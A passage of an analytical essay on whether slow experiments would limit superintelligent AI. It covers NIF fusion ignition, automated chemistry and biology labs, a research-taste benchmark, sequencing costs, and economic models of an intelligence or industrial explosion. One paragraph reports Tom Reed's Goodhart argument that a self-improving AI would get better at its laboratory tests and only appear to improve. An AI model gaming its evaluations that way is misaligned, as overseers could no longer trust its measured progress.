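| The membrane that holds the capsule only | 2,200 | 5.2 |
| All the flaws, in two dimensions | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| All the flaws, in three dimensions | 600 | 1.4 |
| Measured in the experiment | 420 | 1 |

The membrane, a plastic film far thinner than a hair, did more damage in this shot than the uneven X-rays. Known physics explained most of the shortfall once researchers knew which details to include. But they made this calculation four years after the shot, with its measurements to guide them. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) describes a similar improvement from adding effects that researchers identified only after the campaign ended.

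### Ten more years of shots

Debra Callahan (2024) describes the work that followed as a loop. Researchers guess what limits the current design, change the design to fix it, and make quick progress until something else becomes the limit.

In 2013 researchers at the National Ignition Facility reshaped the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable. They then replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, and later made the capsule larger relative to the hohlraum so that it absorbed more of the energy. On 8 August 2021 a shot produced 1.37 MJ from 1.92 MJ of laser light. Attempts to repeat it produced less than 1 MJ, because the capsules had more defects or the implosions were less even. The researchers then raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ and used a thicker capsule that tolerated flaws better. On 5 December 2022 this design produced 3.15 MJ, about 1.5 times the laser energy.

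NIF runs about 400 experiments a year, according to Big Ideas Lab's *NIF Sustainment* (2025), but most study weapons or basic science, or test one part of a fusion design. Kustowski and colleagues put the number of full-scale shots with deuterium and tritium at about ten a year. At that rate, NIF could run only about 100 full tests in the decade between the failed campaign and ignition. Callahan's chart shows only four generations of design between 2011 and 2021, or one every two and a half years.

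Most of that time went into preparing and interpreting the experiments, since an implosion lasts only billionths of a second. Teams submit proposals 8 to 18 months ahead, a new hohlraum can take several months to design and make, and researchers may need months or years to understand a shot. If an AI did the planning and analysis almost instantly, and making and firing the targets took six months per generation, four generations would take two years. The six months is a guess, and some of the later progress also needed better capsules and a more powerful laser. Even so, a much better thinker could probably have saved several years without reducing the number of experiments.

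### The forecast before the successful shot

Before the December 2022 shot, a team at the laboratory combined simulations with data from earlier shots to estimate the chance of ignition. They first ran about 30,000 simulations of the older capsule design, varying eight inputs such as the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of mixing. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the results, because the next step required about a million runs and the full simulation was far too slow for that.

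For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, the researchers then searched for combinations of hidden flaws that would reproduce the measured neutrons, temperature and shape. This showed how much the flaws varied from shot to shot. They applied the same variation to the new design, using a few dozen new simulations to adapt the network. They had to limit the number of simulations because they might have only two weeks' notice of a design.

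The method gave the new design a 48% chance of ignition, compared with 7% for the old one. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* also puts the forecast, made a week before the shot, at around 50%. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure above 70%. One success can't show which figure was better, since a success is only about 1.5 times as likely under a 70% forecast as under a 48% one. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the new laser energy also agreed with the predictions, which is more reassuring than a single success.

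Combining the simulations with data from earlier shots worked because neither was enough alone. The simulations could calculate how a flaw of a given size would affect a given capsule, but not how large the flaws in real shots would be. The earlier shots provided that information, but there were too few of them, all with the old design, to show what a thicker capsule would do. Weather forecasters similarly use observations to correct their models.

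The forecast also required much less extrapolation than the one in 2008. The new design used about 7% more laser energy than the August 2021 shot. Much of the experience behind the original plan came from smaller lasers such as Nova, which delivered up to 40 kilojoules of ultraviolet light, about a thirtieth of the planned 1.22 MJ. Over an increase that large, an error that would be harmless at 7% can make a forecast disastrously wrong.

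### Higher yields and AI designers

The yields have risen since, as the dated list in IFPiLM's *Igniting the future* shows.

| Shot | Laser energy in (MJ) | Fusion energy out (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.20 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

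The two shots in 2025 tested the same improved design, but the second released 72% more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Near ignition, small improvements have large effects, because extra heating causes more fusion, which causes more heating. Even a perfect simulation would therefore need precise measurements of each capsule and laser pulse to predict a particular shot.

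Simulations did help improve the capsule design. Diamond capsules contain some tungsten, which stops stray X-rays from heating the fuel too early. According to *Mix mitigation by continuous capsule doping in high-performance implosions*, high-resolution simulations suggested that the abrupt edges of the tungsten layer caused much of the mixing. The researchers proposed making the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually through the capsule wall instead. The first shot with this design, in February 2025, released about 30% more energy than the July 2023 shot with the same laser energy.

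AI now does some of the design work. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes MADA, a system in which a language model operates the simulation software. In one demonstration, the laboratory gave it a hand-drawn picture of a capsule and a request in plain English. MADA wrote the input files, ran thousands of simulations with different capsule shapes and produced a new design. The laboratory doesn't mention firing a capsule of that design. With about ten full tests a year, NIF can try very few of the designs such a system might suggest. A search through an imperfect model can also favour designs that do well only because of the model's errors, as happened with some of the computed disturbances to rainfall.

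The laser has also become a limit. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that the record yield was still 8.6 MJ in February 2026, and that the facility had temporarily reduced its maximum laser energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ because debris had damaged the optics. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ should allow yields above 30 MJ, but it won't begin operating until 2032, even with enough funding.

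### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. It maintains thousands of warheads using inspections of ageing weapons, laboratory experiments, and simulations that scientists check against records from more than a thousand past tests. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories advise the government on whether the stockpile needs another explosive test, and they have not yet called for one.

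Simulation has only partly replaced experiments in the programme, which mostly maintains or modifies designs close to those the country has already tested. A model has to predict what ageing or a replacement part would change, not how an entirely new kind of weapon would perform. The government also still pays for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which are NIF's main purpose. In October 2025, for example, researchers exposed samples of old and newly made plutonium to neutrons from a 3.6 MJ fusion shot to check how well warheads would survive an attack.

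The nuclear stockpile is weaker evidence about simulation than ignition is, because nobody can check the final prediction without an explosive test. The laboratory that runs NIF could check its predictions about ignition, and the first ones were badly wrong despite its experience with weapons.

### How much a superintelligence could simulate

In both cases, simulation was better at interpolating between experiments than at replacing them. It worked best for designs close to ones already tried, where researchers could use past results to correct its errors. This limit isn't strict, since the December 2022 shot lay slightly outside the range of earlier shots. How far beyond past experiments researchers can trust a simulation depends on how good it is.

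A superintelligence might therefore write simulations that predict much more. It could have noticed before 2010 that the membrane mattered, or found the problem with the tungsten layer years earlier. An October 2023 experiment at NIF strongly supports this reply. It achieved ignition with only 1.9 MJ of laser energy, producing 2.4 MJ, and the laser had already reached 1.86 MJ in 2012. The 2012 team mostly needed a better design and better capsules, and a good enough simulation could have supplied the design.

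A fusion capsule contains about 10²⁰ atoms, far too many to simulate one by one, so every practical simulation code uses averages, such as how strongly hot diamond absorbs X-rays. A superintelligence could calculate many of these averages more accurately than people can, but it would still have to find out whether its approximations held under conditions that nobody had produced before. It would also have to measure the defects in the capsules that a real factory makes.

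A superintelligence could, however, choose shots to test the simulation instead of repeatedly trying for a higher yield. The 2012 reviewers wanted the programme to move towards this approach if its last attempts failed. A superintelligence that started this way in 2009 might have needed two or three generations of targets instead of the five or so that people needed, with far less time between them. Getting the design right without any full-scale shots would have required a model that was already accurate about the mixing, the X-ray drive and the membrane, and in 2009 nobody had the measurements to confirm that a model was accurate.

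## Laboratories run by machines

The National Ignition Facility can run only about ten full fusion tests a year, so its researchers must choose each one carefully. But in much of chemistry and biology, an experiment fits in a small tube and takes hours, and a robot can do the handling. In these fields, an AI that couldn't replace experiments with reasoning might run thousands of them instead. Researchers have now built enough automated laboratories to show which parts of the work automation speeds up and which it doesn't.

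### How the loop works

In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment.

The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Researchers give the system a list of target compounds that calculations predict to be stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients, on the principle that similar compounds need similar ingredients. A second model suggests a heating temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and carry it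 to an X-ray machine.

The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each crystalline compound produces its own pattern of peaks. *X-ray diffraction* measures the powder's pattern, and software compares it with those of known and predicted compounds to estimate how much of the powder is the target.

If the target makes up less than half of the powder, another program designs a new recipe. This program records which pairs of compounds react and what they form. When a new recipe would pass through the same intermediate products as an old one, the program can infer the outcome from the old result and skip the test. This can rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for a target.

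### The 41 new materials

In November 2023 the Berkeley team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. It had tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected that the analysis had serious problems. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that people had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples, and concluded that none was a new material.

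Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerned *compositional disorder*. A calculation might predict a crystal in which iron and chromium atoms alternate in a fixed order. In a real sample, the two metals may occupy the same positions at random, and chemists may have known that disordered version for decades. Both versions have nearly the same spacing between atoms, so their X-ray patterns look very similar, except that the ordered one should produce some extra peaks. The A-Lab's database contained only ordered predictions. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

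They also found that the software often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the fitting was at a "completely novice human level" and had led the team to misidentify some products. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

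About two years after the original paper, the team published an *Author Correction* in the same journal, *Nature*. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, leaving 40 successes out of 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. The other four were inconclusive because other known compounds could explain their patterns.

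Both sides can be largely right. The correction counts a target as made if the sample contains an ordered or partly disordered version of it, so the A-Lab may have produced 36 of its targets without discovering anything new. That is still a respectable result for a robot that had never tried these recipes, but it is much less than "41 novel compounds" implies.

The robots prepared and measured samples quickly, and the dispute was over what the measurements meant. It took about two years to reach an agreed count of what the 17 days of experiments had produced.

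Palgrave found most of the errors without new experiments, by looking at the published data and knowing more about crystals. A better reasoner inside the laboratory, such as a superintelligence, could have found them before publication. Better reasoning alone would not have resolved the four inconclusive compounds. If two compounds fit an X-ray pattern equally well, someone has to make another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

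The A-Lab also provides less evidence about learning from experiments than its reputation suggests. Of the 36 confirmed targets, 30 came from the first recipes, which the software had based on published work. The program that learned from failures added only six. Slow reactions prevented the A-Lab from making 11 of the 17 targets it missed. Chemists have standard remedies for slow reactions, such as heating a sample for longer or grinding it again halfway through, but the A-Lab's software couldn't select either one.

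Materials researchers have since become more careful. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a project to make lithium compounds that conduct ions. The team used automated analysis during the experiments, then inspected every X-ray pattern again by hand. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) covers 240 syntheses, and a human specialist checked all the results. The confusion over disorder has continued after the A-Lab dispute. In a seminar on *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Mikkel Juelsholt of Humboldt University in Berlin gave the example of a compound proposed by Microsoft's MatterGen, a newer AI system.

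### Thirty thousand mixtures in six months

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes the largest recent experiment with a well-documented gain. Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by *cell-free synthesis*, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 interpreted the results and planned the next round.

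*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a much simpler task, mixing dyes until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a target. The table compares both with the A-Lab.

| Laboratory | Experiments | Time | Result | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, as corrected | 353 recipes | 17 days | 36 of 57 targets made | Chose the targets and rechecked every X-ray pattern |
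| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures in six rounds | 6 months | Protein 40% cheaper per gram | Wrote the robots' protocols, loaded ingredients, improved the DNA and the bacterial extract |
| Dye mixing | 288 mixtures in six runs of 48 | Just over 24 hours | A language model needed fewer rounds than a standard method | None during the runs |

The protein result is a real gain on a problem other researchers had worked hard on. The new recipe cut the cost of making a standard test protein to $422 a gram, from $698 with the previous best recipe, published in August 2025. It also raised the yield by 27%.

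GPT-5's contribution to this is harder to judge. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after people had switched to a better DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the previous best recipe. Nobody ran a comparison in which human experts or a simpler program directed the same robots. However, GPT-5 suggested several useful ingredients before it had seen that paper, which is good evidence that it understood the chemistry.

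People also had to reduce the noise in the results. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures gave very different yields, with a spread of more than 40% of the average. Finding the cause required someone who could inspect a cloudy liquid and work out what had gone wrong. Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. This reduced the typical spread to 17%, which, by the sample-size formula, cut the number of repeats needed for a given precision by more than four-fifths.

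Only about five days of the six months were unavoidable waiting for biology, because each of the six rounds usually needed about 20 hours for the mixtures to produce their protein, and many plates could sit in incubators at once. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. If an AI could plan instantly and the robots were always free, the same six rounds might take a few weeks.

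Screening in small wells predicted the final results imperfectly, because the wells let in less oxygen than the tubes used for the final tests. Of the six best recipes, the one that made the cheapest protein in tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells. A laboratory that relied only on its fastest test might have rejected that recipe. The researchers also tried one of the six recipes on 12 other proteins, and it made only half of them in amounts visible with a standard stain.

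Each round of the dye experiment took only about five minutes. A language model matched the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that weighs promising options against uncertain ones. But dyes are an easy case for a model trained on some chemistry, because a mixture absorbs roughly as much light as its ingredients do combined. A general-purpose optimizer has to learn this from the data.

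Reliability has improved as well. AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory that a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, used AI to plan experiments and control the instruments. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), it stored digital data in DNA and read the data back correctly in a cycle of 11,382 hardware operations. If any single failure would have ruined the run, a 50% chance of success would require fewer than one failure in about 16,000 operations. The run tested AutoDNA's ability to carry out a long procedure, not its ability to make discoveries.

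All these laboratories work within limits that people set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people choose the goal and the tools, and that experts still have to judge whether a result means anything. The remaining human work isn't all intellectual, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, want researchers to count attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can attempt more experiments without confirming more claims. By the A-Lab's figures, 353 attempts led to 36 confirmed targets and perhaps no new materials.

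### Choosing the next experiment

About 70% of the A-Lab's recipes failed to make their targets, so a better choice of recipes could have saved most of its furnace time. The best measurement of how well AI chooses experiments comes from software. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each participant chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent wrote everyone's code. They could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

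The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, typically reaching the same score with less than half the processor time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few problems and the results varied greatly between them. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

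Processor time in TasteVal is a fair stand-in for waiting time, since participants could run only one experiment at a time. If an AI could cut the three years of unavoidable waiting in the earlier ten-year project by a factor of 2.3, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 3.3-fold to about 7.7-fold.

The models may do less well in a physical laboratory. Scoring a solution to these problems usually took under ten minutes and involved little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude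 Fable 5.1, rarely repeated a run to check its result. In a field as noisy as cloud seeding, failing to repeat runs would produce many false discoveries.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for solutions with a component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none among 540 submissions from models, and none among the experts' submissions. The models won by combining and adapting known methods efficiently, and much laboratory work is of that kind.

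More thinking between experiments seemed to help, but not by much. The researchers made one version of Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, and it began to write down predictions and rules for when to abandon a test. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved at all. Models are also getting better at predicting a result without running the experiment. On four of the problems, they have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that the noise allows.

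### More ideas than anyone can test

A survey of scientists gives some idea of what happens when generating ideas speeds up more than testing them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

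These are opinions rather than measurements. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer list of untested ideas could also just mean more bad ideas. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Mihai Codreanu said the study didn't measure the quality of the ideas, though he suspects many are worth considering.

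The same survey found that nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For a mathematician that might mean reading a proof, while for a biologist it can mean doing the experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative.

Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that tests 50 ideas a year, of which one in 20 is right, makes two or three discoveries a year. If AI produces thousands of ideas and ranks them well enough that one in five of those tested is right, the same laboratory makes ten. But ranking can increase the number at most twentyfold, to 50, because the laboratory runs only 50 tests. Further gains would require more tests. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University,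 told Hall that machines can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

### How sequencing got cheap

DNA sequencing shows how much people can reduce a physical bottleneck. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. In 1998 it had finished less than a tenth of the sequence, but it announced completion in April 2003, two years early. About 8% of the genome was so repetitive, though, that it remained unread until 2022.

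The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in October 2007 and less than $8,000 four years later. By 2022 the cost had fallen to around $500, about 1/190,000 of what it was in 2001. A machine can now sequence a genome in about a day.

Most of this came from a new kind of machine. Machines in the 1990s read up to about a hundred DNA fragments at once, each in its own thin tube. The newer ones fix millions or billions of fragments to a glass surface and photograph them all as chemicals add one letter at a time. Two chemists at the University of Cambridge had the idea for the most successful version in 1997, and the company they founded launched its first machine in 2006. An AI could probably have shortened those nine years considerably, since a test of the chemistry took days at most.

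The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen far below its 1998 level, which is a strong reason to distrust estimates that assume experiments can't get faster. But sequencing had several advantages that made it unusually easy to speed up.

DNA is tiny, and an enzyme can copy one fragment into millions of identical ones. Engineers could therefore fit more tests on the same piece of glass with little interference between them. Nobody can copy or shrink a storm, and no two patients are the same.

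Each reaction is also quick, and the answer is easy to check. A sequencer typically reads every part of a genome about 30 times and takes the most common letter at each position. Since most errors are independent, the combined answer is far more accurate than any one reading. A team that improved the machine could test it the same week on DNA whose sequence it already knew. Someone who improves a method of cloud seeding has to wait for the right weather, and has no test storm for which they already know how much rain would fall without seeding.

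A fragment of DNA also has a definite sequence to read, so sequencing doesn't need the comparison group that a drug trial does.

Researchers can study parts of the harder problems with some of the same advantages. They can freeze droplets in a laboratory chamber thousands of times, or test a drug on cells in small wells. A very capable AI would presumably run far more of these experiments and find better ways to do them. It would then have to learn how well the results carry over to a whole cloud or a whole person. Ginkgo's researchers had to make a similar check when they moved from small wells to tubes, and they could do it in about a day. For a drug for scarred lungs, the equivalent check is a trial that treats each patient for a year.

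## How far slow experiments would hold back AI in the wider economy

A year-long trial delays a new drug, but it may not delay the growth of an AI's power over the physical world, because the AI can do other things while it waits. How much slow experiments hold the AI back depends on how well its faster work can make up for them.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as gas can make up for a shortage of coal in heating a town. Inputs are *complements* if it mostly doesn't, as extra left shoes don't make up for missing right ones. The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function covers the whole range with one parameter, ε:

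**research output = ( a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ )^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1) / ε**

C is the amount of thinking that goes into research and E is the amount of experimenting, both as multiples of today's amounts. The weight a is the share of research spending that now goes to labour, about 70% in the United States. When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and unlimited thinking gives unlimited output even with no extra experiments. When ε is below 1, they are complements, and more thinking alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. When ε is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × E^(1−a).

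Suppose AI raises the amount of thinking a thousandfold.

| ε | Output if experiments stay the same | Ceiling with unlimited thinking | Output if experiments also rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 503 | None | 533 |
| 1 | 126 | None | 251 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 123 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

At ε = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, so the ceiling matches the 3.3-fold limit for the ten-year project with three years of waiting. In that row, a thousandfold increase in thinking achieves less than a subsequent tenfold increase in experiments would.

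Better experimental design counts as substitution here. For example, the Israeli team used a weather forecast in place of some of the storms they would otherwise have needed. But ε is probably not constant in such a trial, because no forecast can replace the months of measuring and checking.

### How little anyone knows about ε

The best-known estimates come from AI companies, where the experiments run on computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies that the two are strong substitutes, with ε at about 2.6.

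They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that such experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. On that assumption, the same 27 observations give an ε of about zero. In the thousandfold example, output would rise about 560-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, though AI workers could replace some of the people.

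The evidence is even weaker for physical research. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that software developers can test their work thousands of times without touching the physical world, while drug and chip developers can't. An estimate from AI companies is therefore of little use for judging research on patients or storms, and nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for that research.

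Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents a model that could apply to any field, from cancer drugs to software. Its predictions depend on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. When tasks are complements, making AI better at the tasks it already does brings smaller and smaller gains. Beyond some point, a robot that can handle mice would speed up biology more than a smarter AI would. To find that point in a real field, someone would first have to measure those three things there.

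### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches human effort, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. That is far more than the required increase, which leaves a large margin for physical obstacles such as slow experiments.

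The paper then gives several replies to the objection about experiments. Progress is an average over many fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best possible experiment. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, staffed at first by workers from other jobs and later by robots.

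More laboratories would help a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. The point about averages is less helpful for the wider economy, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself change anything in the physical world.

The size of the margin also depends on ε. In a footnote, the paper combines thinking with physical inputs at ε = 1. If physical inputs don't grow, a tenfold speed-up then needs only about 3.7 times as much thinking as before. At ε = 0.5, no amount of thinking would be enough, because effective research effort could rise at most 3.3-fold. After the paper's discount for duplicated work, progress would be at most 2.5 times as fast until people or robots ran more experiments. In another footnote, the paper concedes that a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear if researchers do the most easily divided work first and end up waiting for experiments that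 have to happen in sequence.

### Economists and weak links

Some economists think the whole economy behaves like the lower rows of the table. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In this model, every task is essential, so the scarcest task, or weakest link, limits total output.

The model fits the historical pattern that huge improvements in machines have raised living standards only gradually. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate rests partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

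In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this faster case gives growth of only 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

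That dispute is mostly about how soon machines will be able to do every job. The weak links in the model are tasks still done by people, who improve slowly. Good enough AI and robots would remove those weak links, but not the year a patient spends in a drug trial. The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of bottleneck, but these forecasts are not evidence about how long experiments take.

### Whether a shortage of data would slow AI down

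An AI that had become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre would still know little about running a factory or a farm. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would learn quickly. Today's models need far more data than people do, so better learning methods must be possible. Forethought expects AI to find such methods using digital tasks, and expects them to work on physical tasks too. The same method can train one program to master chess and another to master Go, even though the chess program can't play Go.

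Gathering the data would then take months. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of recorded experience of each job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought accepts that data problems would slow that explosion. One of them is what it calls the *paradigm tax*. AI will first match human researchers with the help of millions of pages that people have written about current techniques, but nobody will have written such pages about the techniques AI then invents. Forethought would still be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken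 12, 6 and 3 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each step is still half as long as the one before.

The conclusion changes if the delay is a fixed length of time. Adding three months to each step gives 15, 9, 6 and then 4.5 months, and no later step can take less than three. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows more generally that growth can't approach infinity at a particular date unless the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the *generation time*, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be extremely fast, since each trip around the loop might bring a bigger improvement than the last. Shortages of data may well lengthen each step by a proportion, as Forethought says, but waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to respond to treatment adds a fixed time.

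Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that even the software stage would go so smoothly. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He argues that an AI that improved itself against laboratory tests would get better at the tests and only appear to approach superintelligence.

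In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if all its employees wore cameras and described their work aloud, he expects that collecting enough data would take months, that the first attempt to use it would fail, and that such delays would add several years. This is plausible for a first attempt with today's methods, but less so for a much better learner, since new employees become competent at TSMC without watching everyone else.

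Reed argues more convincingly that some of the necessary data don't exist yet. An AI could learn how to make today's chips from recordings of TSMC's staff, but not whether an untried process would work. Similarly, a complete record of cloud seeders' work would not reveal how much snow they add. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree on this and expect experiments that must be done in sequence to cause delays even after AI has learned every existing job.

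### Growing industry with existing technology

An AI might be able to gain a great deal of physical power using only processes that have already been tried. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how industry could grow in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. Forethought guesses that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. It multiplies these guesses and rounds the result to a tenfold increase in physical output. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building.

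Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. US manufacturers each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, so in principle they could duplicate them in two years, and better management by AI might halve that time. The appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of a few years, partly because a new factory usually takes one to two years to build.

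The pace should then increase, because products get cheaper as companies make more of them. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots doubles between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Ten doublings would turn 100,000 humanoid robots into about 100 million. This would take ten years if each doubling took a year, or a little under five and a half years if the pace started at that rate and doubled after every three doublings.

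*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reaches a similar figure using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, replaced the human workers in these tables with robots and computers. He calculated that the whole system could copy itself, and so double, in roughly a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

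Binder's calculation uses the production methods of 2017 and includes no research, so slow experiments can't affect it. But it assumes that AI can already control robots well enough to do the work. Growth would also be slower at first, because industry would have to build the machines that make robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

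Binder also replies to the economists that if machines could do all but one task in 20, the workers they replaced could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Extra workers help less, though, when production is limited by time rather than labour, as when concrete has to set.

Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it to an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, since governments might forbid it, or people might prefer to consume most of the output. Binder replies to the point about governments that some country would eventually allow it and soon become far richer than the rest.

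### Estimating one technology at a time

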